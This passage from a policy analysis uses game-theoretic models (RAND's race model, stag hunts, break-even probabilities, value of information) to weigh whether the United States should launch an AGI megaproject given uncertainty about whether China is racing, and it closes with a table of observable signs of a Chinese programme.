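In his chapter in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, James Fearon challenges H by arguing that AGI, in which he includes superintelligence, would not let its owner conquer a country with well-protected nuclear weapons. North Korea has about 7 per cent of the population of the United States and a tiny economy, yet its nuclear weapons make it fairly safe from invasion. Fearon says nuclear weapons changed war between great powers from something like a wrestling match, which the stronger side usually won, to something more like an auction, in which each side bids by accepting more risk of nuclear war. A weaker country can outbid a stronger one if it cares more about what is at stake.

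To escape this, a country would have to destroy all its rival's nuclear weapons at once or build an almost perfect defence. A successful first strike would depend on thousands of steps that nobody could test together in advance. The rival could add decoys, cut its command systems off from outside networks, and choose attack routes by tossing a coin, which no intelligence could predict because it would lack the necessary information. Missile defence would not stop a bomb smuggled into a city or a torpedo hidden on the seabed. Russia has worked on weapons that avoid missile defences, including a nuclear-powered torpedo called Poseidon.

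Fearon expects AGI to matter in war. Better targeting might help China early in an attack on Taiwan. A country that could disable its enemy's communications while protecting its own would have a large advantage in conventional fighting, at least for a while. He worries more about terrorists using AGI to make biological weapons, but that danger does not depend much on which country builds AGI first.

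*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* replies that a threat can be hard to imagine without being improbable, as viruses were before modern medicine. That is fair, but it doesn't show that the threat is probable. Fearon's best point is that even if a first strike would succeed, a leader could not be sure of that beforehand and would have to stake whole cities on a plan nobody had ever tried. A reckless leader might do so, but most would probably hesitate.

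The next table shows how much depends on this disagreement. It assumes that a Chinese victory would do 400 units of harm if it brought domination and 25 if it did not, and that the megaproject would cut the chance of a Chinese victory from 0.30 to 0.10. It leaves out the risk of provoking China.

| Chance that being first brings domination | H | Sceptic's M | Hawk's M | Sceptic's break-even | Hawk's break-even |
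|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 32.5 | −1.5 | 2.5 | Never build | 0.62 |
| 0.20 | 100 | 12 | 16 | 0.67 | 0.20 |
| 0.50 | 212.5 | 34.5 | 38.5 | 0.41 | 0.09 |

The sceptic's original H of 100 corresponds to a one-in-five chance of domination. If Aschenbrenner persuaded her that the chance was one in two, her break-even probability would fall well inside the range of 0.05 to 0.6 that the evidence on China supports. If Fearon persuaded the hawk that the chance was one in fifty, he should not build at any probability in that range. The top row slightly overstates the case against building, because China would have less reason to attack a project that could not lead to domination, and the programme would therefore do less harm.

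### What the winner would do next

Gwern wants advocates to say what the winner would do with its year or two in the lead. Besides sabotaging its rivals, it could ask the United Nations to ban other AGIs and bomb any country that refused, or placate China by selling it a licence. He doubts that a government would carry out any such plan. He compares these plans to bombing Moscow at once, as the mathematician John von Neumann wanted, which might in theory have preserved the American nuclear monopoly but was never going to happen. He also rejects "ask the AGI" as an answer, since the AGI might recommend one of the plans the government had already refused.

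Aschenbrenner's answer is that the United States would offer China a deal once it was clear that the United States would win. Washington would promise not to interfere in China's affairs and would share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence, and China would accept rules on safety and on the spread of dangerous weapons. He says the United States did something similar with nuclear technology.

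The nuclear precedent is weaker than Aschenbrenner suggests. The Soviet Union built a bomb despite four years of American monopoly. The Non-Proliferation Treaty came in 1968, long after the first Soviet test, and Moscow helped negotiate it. The two rivals agreed to it mainly to keep the bomb from other countries; the United States did not impose it on the Soviet Union. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* adds that Aschenbrenner's plan works only if China does not attack before the United States wins, and if Washington can then intimidate or disarm China without unacceptable harm. The plan also depends on American leaders still wanting safety rules once they no longer have a rival to fear.

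Gwern's question also applies to China. If Washington could do little with a year's lead over a nuclear-armed rival, Beijing might be able to do just as little, and H would then be closer to 25 than to 400. An advocate can answer that Beijing would have fewer scruples about hacking or blackmail. But Beijing would still face American nuclear weapons.

The answer may depend on how fast AI improves after the first AGI. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* considers a slow case, in which competitors soon catch up and not much changes, and a fast case, in which AI improves so quickly that the first project becomes, in effect, a world government. Gwern's question is very hard to answer in the slow case. In the fast case, the winner might not need a plan in advance, but Americans would have to hope that their own government used its power well.

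### The assumptions behind racing

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum identify four assumptions in the case for racing and accept more of them than one might expect.

| Assumption | Their response | An advocate's best reply |
|---|---|---|
| AGI is possible soon | They do not dispute it | None needed |
| A country that alone controls AGI gains a decisive advantage | A small lead may not be enough, and rivals can steal models or sabotage projects | Self-improving AI could turn a small lead into a large one |
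| National security depends on who gains that advantage | They do not dispute it, but the winner would still face catastrophic risks | The same risks would be worse under Chinese control |
| A rival is racing or is likely to | There is no race yet, and racing could start one | A rival could start for its own reasons or race in secret |

They doubt that AI would give any country a decisive advantage because they think of AI progress as a long series of small steps. A country with a level 30 AI might dominate one whose best AI was at level 15, but not one whose best was at level 29. If AI began to improve itself, the leader might get from 15 to 30 before anyone could react. They answer that such rapid improvement would also make loss of control more likely, and if control were lost, no country would have the advantage. This weakens the case for a rushed American project, but a Chinese victory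 would still be dangerous, since Americans would also suffer if a Chinese laboratory lost control of its AI.

They also point out that making AI do what its owners want removes only one of the dangers. The owners could still misuse it, a rival could start a preventive war, and people could gradually hand over power to machines because their competitors were doing so.

Their objection to the claim that a rival is racing doesn't affect M, because M is conditional on China racing. They take no position on whether a country should race against an opponent that is certain to race whatever happens, because they consider such certainty unrealistic. Their argument is therefore mainly about p, D and F.

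Their game tables show this. They start with the game as people who favour racing see it, a prisoner's dilemma in which each country does better by racing whatever the other does, though both would prefer mutual restraint to mutual racing. They then change the payoffs with each argument they add. The final version is a stag hunt, in which restraint is best if the other country is restrained and racing is best if it races. The last three columns of the table below apply the break-even rule to their payoffs.

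| Version of the game | Both hold back | Race alone | Both race | Hold back alone | F | M | Break-even |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case for racing | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 | −1 | 2 | Always race |
| With the dangers of a race | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 | −1 | 1 | Always race |
| With doubts about a decisive advantage | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| With the benefits of cooperation | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0.67 |

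Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that only the order of the payoffs matters, so it is a coincidence that the last figure matches the sceptic's. But by that order, in every version, a country does better to race if its rival is racing. They admit that they may have been too generous to racing here, since human extinction could be much worse than domination by a rival. If a race between two countries were likely enough to cause extinction, M would be negative.

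"Holding back" in this game is also more drastic than leaving AGI to American companies, so without a megaproject the United States would probably do better than the worst payoff of 0. M is therefore smaller for a megaproject than for racing in general.

### A Chinese victory and a close second

The numbers so far are based on the assumption that every American victory is equally good. Aschenbrenner's argument about safety implies that a narrow victory is worse than a comfortable one, because a country with a rival just behind it has no time to be careful. A megaproject could therefore be worth something even if China was never going to win.

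But a longer lead does not create more time overall. Suppose American companies would reach AGI in 30 months and China in 36. A megaproject that saved a year would get the US there in 18 months and extend its lead from 6 months to 18. China would still arrive in month 36, so the twelve months added to the lead would come out of the time before the first American AGI.

That could be a good exchange, because safety researchers would have a more capable system to study during those twelve months, and the system might do some of the research itself. But it could also be a bad one. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that if development goes twice as fast, researchers have half as long to learn from each generation of models before the next replaces it. Legislatures and diplomats would also have less time to prepare, and more powerful AI would not necessarily make them faster.

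The table below includes the chance of a close finish, in which China finishes within a year after the United States. A close finish does 20 units of harm because it makes the United States hurry, and a Chinese victory does 100. The last two columns subtract the programme's own harm of 8 or 4 units.

| China's position | Chance that China is first, without and with a megaproject | Chance of a close second, without and with | Sceptic's M | Hawk's M |
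|---|---|---|---|---|
| Would probably win, but a megaproject could stop it | 0.80, 0.40 | 0.15, 0.35 | 28 | 32 |
| Would probably win whatever Washington did | 0.80, 0.78 | 0.15, 0.15 | −6 | −2 |
| Would probably come a close second, and Washington would use a longer lead to be careful | 0.05, 0.02 | 0.85, 0.45 | 3 | 7 |
| Would probably come a close second, and Washington would hurry anyway | 0.05, 0.02 | 0.85, 0.45 | −5 | −1 |

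In the last row, the only benefit of a longer lead is that it lowers the chance of a Chinese victory by three percentage points, because the United States is as hasty as it would be in a close race.

The case for building is strongest if China would otherwise win and a megaproject could change that result. It is much weaker if China would come a close second. The break-even probability is 0.89 for the sceptic, who uses an M of 3, and 0.36 for the hawk, who uses an M of 7.

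Chinese models are four to seven months behind US models, so China looks more likely to finish a close second than to win. Whether M is positive may then depend on whether the US government would slow down once it had a comfortable lead. Forethought suspects that a project created to beat China would be politically harder to pause, even with a longer lead.

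## Calculating when the China estimate decides the answer

The sceptic and the hawk arrived at F and M by adding up separate harms. A 2025 model by Abraham and colleagues at the RAND Corporation, an American policy research institute, calculates similar losses from four quantities. With so few inputs, an analyst can work out when the decision about a megaproject depends on China.

### The RAND model

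Two countries each choose once between a baseline pace and an accelerated one, without knowing what the other will do. Accelerating means moving resources away from reducing risk. One country then builds AGI first and gets A. The other gets B, the value of using AGI that a rival has built. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the slower country still comes first with probability x, below one half.

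If either country accelerates, both also suffer a shared harm, c, when AGI arrives. This harm includes misuse, loss of control and war between great powers, and c is the same whether one country accelerates or both do.

| United States | China | Payoff to the United States |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Baseline | 0.5A + 0.5B |
| Accelerates | Baseline | (1 − x)A + xB − c |
| Baseline | Accelerates | xA + (1 − x)B − c |
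| Accelerates | Accelerates | 0.5A + 0.5B − c |

A country at the baseline pace is still working toward AGI and may reach it first. Baseline can therefore reasonably represent leaving the work to American companies, and acceleration can represent the megaproject.

If China stays at baseline, accelerating raises the American chance of being first from 0.5 to 1 − x. If China accelerates, it raises the chance from x to 0.5. The rise is 0.5 − x in both cases, and being first instead of second is worth A − B, so the expected gain from accelerating is:

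g = (0.5 − x)(A − B)

If g is larger than c, the game is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each country is worse off by c if both accelerate than if both show restraint. If c is larger than g, it is a coordination game, or stag hunt. Katzke and Futerman describe the race to superintelligence as this second kind of game, which they call a trust dilemma.

### From the payoffs to a probability

Abraham and colleagues' table is enough to calculate how sure a country must be that its rival will accelerate before it should accelerate too, though they do not ask this question themselves.

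Subtracting the second row from the first gives F, which is c − g. Subtracting the third row from the fourth gives M, which is g because c appears in both rows and cancels. The break-even probability, F/(F + M), is therefore:

(c − g) / c = 1 − g/c

Suppose A is 100, B is 20 and x is 0.3. Then g is 0.2 × 80 = 16. If c is 40, the United States should build only if the probability that China is racing is above 1 − 16/40 = 0.60.

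The cancelling of c is convenient but hard to believe. It means that once China has a crash programme, an American one adds no danger at all, however dangerous such programmes are. Abraham and colleagues list this among their model's limitations. One way to repair it is to add a cost, d, for the extra danger from American acceleration when China is already accelerating. The last row of the table becomes 0.5A + 0.5B − c − d, so M falls to g − d while F remains c − g. The break-even probability becomes:

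(c − g) / (c − d)

With suitable values of c and d, this reproduces both running examples.

| | Sceptic (c = 40, d = 4) | Hawk (c = 20, d = 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Both at baseline | 60 | 60 |
| Only the United States accelerates | 36 | 56 |
| Only China accelerates | 4 | 24 |
| Both accelerate | 16 | 40 |
| F = c − g | 24 | 4 |
| M = g − d | 12 | 16 |
| Break-even probability | 0.67 | 0.20 |

The two agree about the prize and the odds, and now disagree only about c and d, the dangers of hurrying.

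### When the estimate matters

If c is below g, F is negative, and if d is also below g, the United States should build regardless of what China does. This is the prisoner's dilemma. People who use it to argue for a megaproject don't need to show that China is racing, because the United States should accelerate even if China has no interest in AGI. An advocate who insists both that the race is a prisoner's dilemma and that China is racing is either adding an unnecessary premise or doesn't really believe the game is a prisoner's dilemma.

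If d and c are both greater than g, M is negative and the United States should not build, even if China is certainly racing. The extra danger from a second crash programme would outweigh the better chance of winning.

The estimate of China decides the answer if g lies between d and c. This is the case for both the sceptic and the hawk. Both think they are playing a coordination game, but they differ about which choice is safer. Game theorists distinguish the outcome that is best for both players from the one that is less risky for a player who can't be sure what the other will do. *Emergent Prosociality in Multi-Agent Games Through Gifting* (2021), a study of cooperation between software agents, gives an example. Two players who hunt a stag together get 2 each, a player who forages gets 1 whatever the other does, and a player who hunts while the other forages gets −2. Hunting together is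 best for both, but a player should forage if the chance that the other will forage is above 0.25. Restraint is the safer choice for the sceptic, whose break-even probability is above one half, and acceleration is the safer choice for the hawk.

The rule reverses if d is larger than c and g lies between them. Two crash programmes might, for example, start a war that neither would have started alone. Suppose c is 14, d is 24 and g is still 16. Building alone is then worth 2 units, but building against a racing China loses 8, so the United States should build only if the probability that China is racing is below 0.20. Evidence that China is racing would then be a reason not to build. This is a game of chicken, in which each side wants to do the opposite of the other. Abraham and colleagues consider chicken unrealistic for AGI, and in their version it is, because it would require the slower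 country to be more likely to win. Once d is in the model, chicken requires only that a second programme be more dangerous than the first.

### How much danger a second programme adds

Much depends on d, which is probably the least studied quantity in the argument. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2025) in effect sets it to zero. Tan models a race already under way, in which each country assumes the other will accelerate, and finds that a catastrophe both would suffer cancels out of the decision about when to deploy AGI. A bigger catastrophe therefore deters neither country, and it widens what Tan calls the "suicide region", the conditions under which countries deploy AGI even though they expect to lose by it.

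Tan contrasts this with Abraham and colleagues, who consider the choice before a race begins. In the terms used here, Tan sets p at 1. If d is zero, a country should then build whenever being first is worth anything, which is Tan's result.

The cancelling works only if waiting does not make a catastrophe less likely. Suppose the only danger is loss of control, and each crash programme has an independent 10 per cent chance of causing it. The risk is 10 per cent with one programme and 19 per cent with two, so the second adds 9 points and d is nine-tenths of c. The hawk's d would then be 18 and the sceptic's 36. Both are above 16, so neither should build even if China were certain to race.

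If the first AGI can stop any later one from causing harm, d no longer includes the risk from the loser's programme and is mostly the risk that a close race makes the winner careless. An advocate who believes that being first is decisive therefore has a good reason to think d is small, but that belief also implies that a careless winner would be more dangerous.

### How far each input moves the answer

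The table keeps A at 100 and B at 20 and varies the other three inputs.

| c | d | x = 0.2 (g = 24) | x = 0.3 (g = 16) | x = 0.4 (g = 8) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | Always build | Always build | 0.20 |
| 10 | 4 | Always build | Always build | 0.33 |
| 10 | 12 | Always build | Always build | Never build |
| 20 | 0 | Always build | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| 20 | 4 | Always build | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 20 | 12 | Always build | 0.50 | Never build |
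| 40 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| 40 | 4 | 0.44 | 0.67 | 0.89 |
| 40 | 12 | 0.57 | 0.86 | Never build |
| 80 | 0 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| 80 | 4 | 0.74 | 0.84 | 0.95 |
| 80 | 12 | 0.82 | 0.94 | Never build |

The evidence on China supports a probability between about 0.05 and 0.6. Only ten of the 36 results fall in that range, and two of those are at its upper edge. In nine others the United States should build regardless, and in the remaining 17 it should not build at any probability the evidence supports. These counts show that the China estimate can easily be irrelevant, but not that it usually is, because a table with other values would give other proportions.

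With d at zero, the China estimate changes the answer only if c is between about 1.05 and 2.5 times g. Below that range, the prize is large enough to justify the project whatever the estimate, and above it the shared danger is large enough to rule the project out. Someone who thinks hurrying would do three times as much expected harm as the improved odds are worth can therefore ignore the argument about Beijing's intentions.

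The next table changes one input at a time and keeps the others at the sceptic's or the hawk's values. It halves and doubles the prize and the shared danger, and varies x and d over the ranges in the table above.

| Input | Change | Sceptic's break-even | Hawk's break-even |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value of being first, A − B | From 40 to 160 | 0.89 to 0.22 | 0.60 to always build |
| Shared danger, c | From half to double | 0.25 to 0.84 | Always build to 0.60 |
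| Slower side's chance, x | From 0.2 to 0.4 | 0.44 to 0.89 | Always build to 0.60 |
| Extra danger, d | From 0 to 12 | 0.60 to 0.86 | 0.20 to 0.50 |

For the sceptic, the value of being first has the largest effect, followed by the shared danger, the slower side's chance and the extra danger. For the hawk, the first three tie, because with d at zero only the ratio of g to c matters, and each of these changes either halves that ratio or raises it to at least 1. The extra danger comes last in both columns, partly because the range stops at 12. If d were nine-tenths of c, it would decide the answer by itself.

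The value of being first is also what people disagree about most. Aschenbrenner and Fearon disagree about whether being first brings domination at all. Abraham and colleagues add that the second country might benefit from the first one's work, which would make B nearly as large as A or even larger. A fast follower presumably hopes for this. If B were 80 instead of 20, g would fall to 4 and the hawk's break-even probability would rise to 0.80.

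Governments could also change A − B deliberately. Tan suggests that the winner share the prize, combined with making developers liable for the harm they cause. If Washington and Beijing could agree on terms that cut the gap between first and second from 80 units to 40, the break-even probabilities would rise to 0.89 and 0.60. But the winner would have to keep its promise to share after winning.

### Provocation

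A megaproject that pushes China into racing can make the estimate of China matter even if c is below g. In RAND's payoffs, K, the cost to the United States of China racing once the United States has built, is g + d. Adding the expected cost of provocation to F gives:

p > (c − g + D(g + d)) / (c − d)

As before, D is the rise in the probability of a race that building causes.

Suppose c is 14, d is 0 and g is 16. Building gains the United States 2 units if China stays at baseline, so it should always build if doing so doesn't provoke China. But if China joins the race in response, the United States loses 16 units. If building raises the probability of a race by 0.3, the break-even probability becomes (−2 + 4.8)/14 = 0.20. The United States should then hold back at a p of 0.1, because any race that followed would probably not have happened otherwise. It should build at a p of 0.4, because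 China is more likely to race anyway.

In this example, provocation changes the decision only if D is above 2/16, or 0.125. On the earlier middling estimates, that requires about a one-in-four chance that a megaproject would persuade Chinese leaders who are not yet seeking to be first to start doing so. The further c falls below g, the more provocation is needed to change the decision.

Here the hawk's K is 16, the lower of the two values he used before, and the sceptic's is 20, up from 16. Two people can agree on F and M and still disagree about K, which is how much worse the world becomes when China joins in.

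### A prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt

*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an August 2026 essay by a philosophy teacher, derives the boundary between the two games differently. It concerns superintelligence, and its payoffs depend mainly on the chance, q, that whoever builds it loses control. Winning is worth W and losing is worth −W. Doom is worse for both sides by an amount Z. If neither side builds, both get zero. If both build, each has an even chance of winning.

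A country that builds alone can expect (1 − q)W − qZ. That is better than zero, which makes the game a prisoner's dilemma, only if q is below:

W / (W + Z)

Above that point, the game is a stag hunt. The point is 10 per cent if doom is nine times as bad as winning is good, and 1 per cent if doom is 99 times as bad.

The essay is partly a reply to Hunter Ash, who argued that deterrence can't work for AGI unless the chance of doom is "well north of 50%". In the essay's model, that would be right only if doom were no worse than winning is good. Dario Amodei and Elon Musk have both put the chance at 10 per cent or more, so by their estimates an agreement not to build could be stable if doom is more than nine times as bad as winning is good. A commenter objects that someone who imagines the winner shaping the whole future of the universe might value winning as much as they fear doom, which would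 move the switch point back to 50 per cent.

A possible agreement is still a long way from a good reason to hold back alone. The essay does not calculate a break-even probability, but its payoffs give F = qZ − (1 − q)W and M = (1 − q)W, so the figure is:

1 − (1 − q)W / (qZ)

This has the same form as 1 − g/c. It is zero at the switch point, so a country just above that point should hold back only if it is almost certain that its rival will too. If doom is nine times as bad as winning is good, the evidence on China can change the decision only when q is between about 10.5 and 22 per cent. For any p from 0.05 to 0.6, the country should build if q is below that range and hold back if q is above it. The author acknowledges that the hard part of a treaty would be verification and assurance.

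The essay also correctly points out that the switch point does not depend on how bad losing would be, so Ash's fear of losing can't turn a stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma. But the fear can still change what a country should do. With q at 0.2 and Z at nine times W, the break-even value of p is 0.56 if losing is as bad as winning is good. If losing is five times as bad, M triples and the break-even value falls to 0.29. The game is a stag hunt in both cases, but someone who puts p at 0.4 should hold back in the first and build in the second.

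These percentages don't apply directly to the megaproject. The essay compares building superintelligence with nobody building it, but Washington's alternative to a megaproject is to leave development to a group of companies, which already carries some risk of doom.

*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), also from RAND, reaches a more pessimistic conclusion. Root starts with a game, played once, between the United States and China in which cooperation brings the most economic growth, but each side does better by sabotaging the other. He then adds "wonder weapons" that might come from AGI breakthroughs, repeated play and the possibility of pre-emptive strikes, and each makes the competition worse. Cooperation becomes possible only when he includes accumulating shared risks, such as misuse, misalignment and proliferation. As in the other models,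 a country has no reason for restraint until the shared danger exceeds the gain from competing.

Sabotage is also an alternative to the megaproject. If disrupting a Chinese programme raised the United States' chance of winning at the baseline pace from 0.3 to 0.4, g would fall from 16 to 8 and the hawk's break-even probability would rise from 0.20 to 0.60. These figures leave out the risk that China would retaliate.

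### Equal players

The RAND model assumes that the United States and China are equally likely to win if they move at the same pace. But the United States is ahead, and a China that isn't racing is even less likely to win. This matters a lot because a false alarm is tolerable in the model partly because it raises the American chance of being first from 0.5 to 0.7.

Suppose instead that the United States would be first with probability 0.95 if China were not racing, and that a megaproject would raise this to 0.97. The gain from a needless megaproject would then be 0.02 × 80 = 1.6 units instead of 16. If everything else stayed the same, F would be 38.4 for the sceptic and 18.4 for the hawk, and their break-even probabilities would rise to 0.76 and 0.53. The hawk's would stay at 0.20 only if c fell from 20 to 5.6. The "always build" case would also be much rarer, since it would require c to be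 below 1.6. An American lead therefore weakens the argument that the United States should build regardless of what China does.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models a contest between unequal players, a leader and a follower. Each chooses between racing to superintelligence, which carries a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe if that side wins, and pausing to make development as safe as possible. A country that pauses slows down but stays in the contest. C is the harm from uncontrolled superintelligence, expressed as a multiple of the benefit of a safe win. The table applies the paper's formulas to a winner-takes-all race with little uncertainty about what it takes to build superintelligence.

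| Country | Should pause if its rival pauses | Should pause even if its rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Either of two level countries | C above 1.6 | C above 8.9 |
| Leader with an 88% chance of winning at equal pace | Any C | C above 1.4 |
| Follower with a 12% chance | C above 3.6 | C above 16.4 |

A country needs to know what its rival will do only if C lies between the country's two thresholds. That range runs from 1.6 to 8.9 for evenly matched countries, but only from zero to 1.4 for the leader when one country is ahead. If the leader pauses while the follower races, the leader's chance of winning falls from 88 to 62 per cent, but it avoids the risk that its own victory ends in catastrophe.

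The follower's thresholds are less comforting, because if C is between 1.4 and 3.6, the leader should pause and the follower should race to overtake it. Roussel and colleagues call this "subversion". They find that the pressure to race is strongest when the two sides are almost level, so the narrow gap between American and Chinese models is a reason to worry. Greater uncertainty about whether anyone can build superintelligence makes pausing easier to justify. Doubling that uncertainty lowers the thresholds for level countries from 1.6 and 8.9 to 0.8 and 2.2.

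A pause in this model means a moratorium on superintelligence, which is a much bigger step than declining to start a megaproject, so the thresholds do not apply directly to the US government's decision whether to start one.

### Shared beliefs

In the RAND model, both governments have the same view of the prize and the danger. But an American official who is convinced that the countries are in a coordination game still has to judge whether Chinese leaders agree. Suppose the sceptic puts c at 40 and Beijing puts it at 10. With g at 16, Beijing sees a prisoner's dilemma and will race if it can. On the earlier estimate, China would have the means with probability 0.75, so p is 0.75 and the sceptic should build, even though she fears a catastrophe more than Beijing does.

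If Chinese leaders saw a prisoner's dilemma, they would probably be racing by now, so the lack of a visible central project is some evidence that they don't. They may think the danger is large, AGI is far off, or being first is worth little.

Roussel and colleagues argue that governments increasingly take the danger seriously. They cite American opinion polls, the 28 countries that signed the Bletchley Declaration on AI risks in 2023, and the safety institutes that followed. Most of this evidence is from the United States and its allies, so it's a poor guide to Beijing's estimate of c. Abraham and colleagues conclude that for two privately worried governments to cooperate, each must know that the other is worried and be able to check what the other is doing.

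### One winner and two players

In the RAND model, exactly one of two countries builds AGI, and the contest then ends. In practice, the loser could still build its own, which would make d larger. In the comments on the August essay, its author notes that if a losing side's AI could also cause doom, above some level of risk neither side would want to build AGI even if the other did.

The model also omits companies. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, analyse firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. When the same resources are spread over more firms, more goes into speed and the risk of doom rises. Above a critical market size, firms race even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them. Merging firms can help in some circumstances, and so can a cautious public project.

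This partly supports the earlier argument that merging the American laboratories could be safer. If a merger lowered the hawk's c from 20 to 15, he should always build. But if the extra caution also halved g from 16 to 8, his break-even probability would be 0.47. Abraham and colleagues define acceleration as giving up some safety for speed, so their model doesn't include a cautious megaproject.

### A single choice

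Because governments can change their plans every year, Abraham and colleagues also model a race with many rounds. AGI may arrive in any round, and the countries earn smaller returns from AI until it does. If each country keeps to one pace, its total payoff is its original payoff plus its return per round times the average number of rounds before AGI.

Suppose AGI has a 10 per cent chance of arriving each year, so that an average of nine years pass before the year it arrives. If a needless megaproject set back ordinary US AI business by one unit a year, the hawk's F would rise from 4 to 13. With M still at 16, his break-even probability would be 13/29, or 0.45. If the chance were 50 per cent a year, an average of one year would pass first, F would be 5, and the break-even probability would be 5/21, or 0.24. People who expect AGI soon can therefore give less weight to how a crash programme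 affects the rest of the AI industry. If the programme instead helped that industry by one unit a year, a long wait would make building worthwhile even if China was not racing.

Repetition also lets the countries threaten each other. Each can stay at baseline as long as the other does and accelerate permanently if it doesn't. Abraham and colleagues show that this can sustain restraint if AGI is probably many rounds away and mutual restraint leaves both countries better off in the meantime than mutual acceleration would. The threat weakens as AGI gets closer because fewer rounds are left to carry it out. This may partly explain why Root finds that repetition makes matters worse while Abraham and colleagues find that it can help, although the two models also give their players different choices.

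Danger that builds up over many rounds can also change the game. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), unsafe development gives a higher payoff in every round, and two players get 2 each if both are unsafe and 1 each if both are safe. Without any further risk there is no dilemma, because both players do better by being unsafe. But each unsafe choice adds to a player's risk of losing everything at the end. Once the highest risk a player can accumulate exceeds about 13 per cent, both would do better over the whole race by staying safe, even though the unsafe choice still gives a higher payoff in each round.

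Restraint over many rounds also depends on seeing what the rival does. The firms in *Racing to Ruin* (2026) prefer to stop if and only if their rivals stop, provided the risk of disaster is high enough relative to profits. When they cannot properly observe whether a rival has stopped, the race becomes a war of attrition, in which each keeps going, hoping the other will give up first.

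## Choosing while still unsure: gathering evidence, waiting and partial steps

Washington can learn more about China before deciding on a megaproject, and take smaller steps in the meantime. Delaying the decision makes sense only if what it learns could change its choice, and if it could still act in time.

### What better knowledge is worth

Suppose the sceptic, whose F is 24 and M is 12, puts the probability that China is racing at 0.4. Her expected loss is 0.6 × 24 = 14.4 units if Washington builds and 0.4 × 12 = 4.8 if it does not, so she opposes building. If she could learn for certain what China was doing, she would support building only if China was racing, and her expected loss would fall from 4.8 to zero. The value of information is the amount by which learning something before deciding reduces the expected loss. For perfect information, it is the smaller of pM and (1 − p)F.

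Real evidence is less reliable. Suppose a sign appears 80 per cent of the time if China is racing and 20 per cent of the time if it is not. If China is racing in 40 of 100 possible cases, the sign appears in 32 of those and in 12 of the other 60. When the sign appears, the probability that China is racing rises to 32/44, or 0.73, and the sceptic should build. When it doesn't, the probability falls to 8/56, or 0.14, and she should not.

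Even with the sign, she builds needlessly in 12 cases out of 100 and fails to build against a racing China in 8. Her expected loss is 0.12 × 24 + 0.08 × 12 = 3.84, which is 0.96 units lower than without the sign. That is a fifth of the reduction she would get from perfect information.

Waiting for the sign also delays any megaproject. Let L be the extra harm of a late start if China is racing. She bears it in the 32 cases where China is racing and the sign appears, so it adds 0.32L to her expected loss. Waiting is worthwhile only if 0.32L is less than the benefit of 0.96, so L must be below 3. Since she puts the harm of losing the race at 100 units, a delay that raised China's chance of winning from 10 to 13 per cent would cancel the whole benefit.

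If L is above 3, the sceptic should ignore the sign and not build, which is what she would have done without it. Waiting means giving something up only for someone who would otherwise build now, as the hawk would at most of the probabilities below. The table uses the same sign and leaves out provocation.

| Probability that China is racing | Perfect information saves (sceptic, hawk) | The sign saves (sceptic, hawk) | Highest acceptable L (sceptic, hawk) |
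|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 1.2, 1.6 | 0, 0.56 | –, 7 |
| 0.25 | 3.0, 3.0 | 0, 1.60 | –, 8 |
| 0.40 | 4.8, 2.4 | 0.96, 0.64 | 3, 2 |
| 0.60 | 7.2, 1.6 | 3.84, 0 | 8, – |

Evidence is most useful to people who are close to changing their minds. If the starting probability is 0.25, the sign can't change the sceptic's decision, because it would raise the probability only to 0.57 and she needs 0.67 to build. The hawk gains nothing from the sign if the starting probability is 0.60, since he would build even if it did not appear.

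The risk of provoking China makes waiting much more attractive to the hawk. Suppose he puts p at 0.4, thinks building would raise the chance of a race by 0.1, and sets K, the loss if China races after the United States has built, at 32. His expected loss from building now is 2.4 + 3.2 = 5.6, with the 3.2 coming from provocation. If he waits for the sign, he builds in only a fifth of the cases where China is not racing, which reduces the expected loss from provocation to 0.64 and brings his total to 2.4. With the risk of provocation included, he can accept an L of up to 10 instead of 2.

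L depends partly on how easy it is to catch up. Kritik Bakış's *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* contrasts a world in which followers quickly copy breakthroughs with one in which the leader's hardware, expertise and data are hard to reproduce. If copying is easy, both the harm from starting late and the gain from starting early are small.

Some people hold beliefs that no evidence could change. In May 2025, Michael Kuiken of the USCC said he assumes China's "best is behind the curtain" and that "we should assume that at all times" (The Washington Times, 2025). Waiting for more evidence is pointless for someone who treats both a visible Chinese project and the lack of one as reasons to build.

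### Signs worth watching

CSET's *China's Advanced AI Research* has already proposed a "watchboard" that would use public sources and keyword lists to track who in China was working towards general AI. In August 2026, *Superpowers and AGI*, from the Washington think tank CNAS, recommended that the United States track both the inputs to AGI and the performance of frontier models. The table lists five signs relevant to whether China is racing to build AGI.

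| Sign | What it would suggest | What outsiders could see | How China could hide or fake it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies' chips pooled for one programme | The leadership has put AGI ahead of other uses of AI | Large new sites, but not who uses them | Link existing data centres, or describe the programme as a public cloud service |
| State takeover of laboratories | The leadership wants to direct the research | Changes of ownership and senior staff | Give orders privately and leave the owners in place |
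| Secrecy about research | The laboratories have results worth protecting | Fewer papers and open models, within months | Keep publishing second-best work |
| Limits on researchers' travel | Officials fear losing people or secrets | Absences from conferences, and what colleagues say | Stop only the few who matter |
| Unexplained use of power and chips | There is a large project that nobody has announced | Cooling equipment, power lines and gaps in sales records | Build beside heavy industry, or split the project among small sites |

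Pooled chips would be the strongest evidence, because taking computing power from companies that are earning money with it is expensive, and a government with no interest in AGI would have little reason to do so. The other signs have more innocent explanations. Laboratories may stop releasing open models because they want to charge for them, and officials may restrict travel because they worry about American recruiters. The state already owns part of DeepSeek, so buying more shares would be weak evidence unless it came with control over what the company trains.

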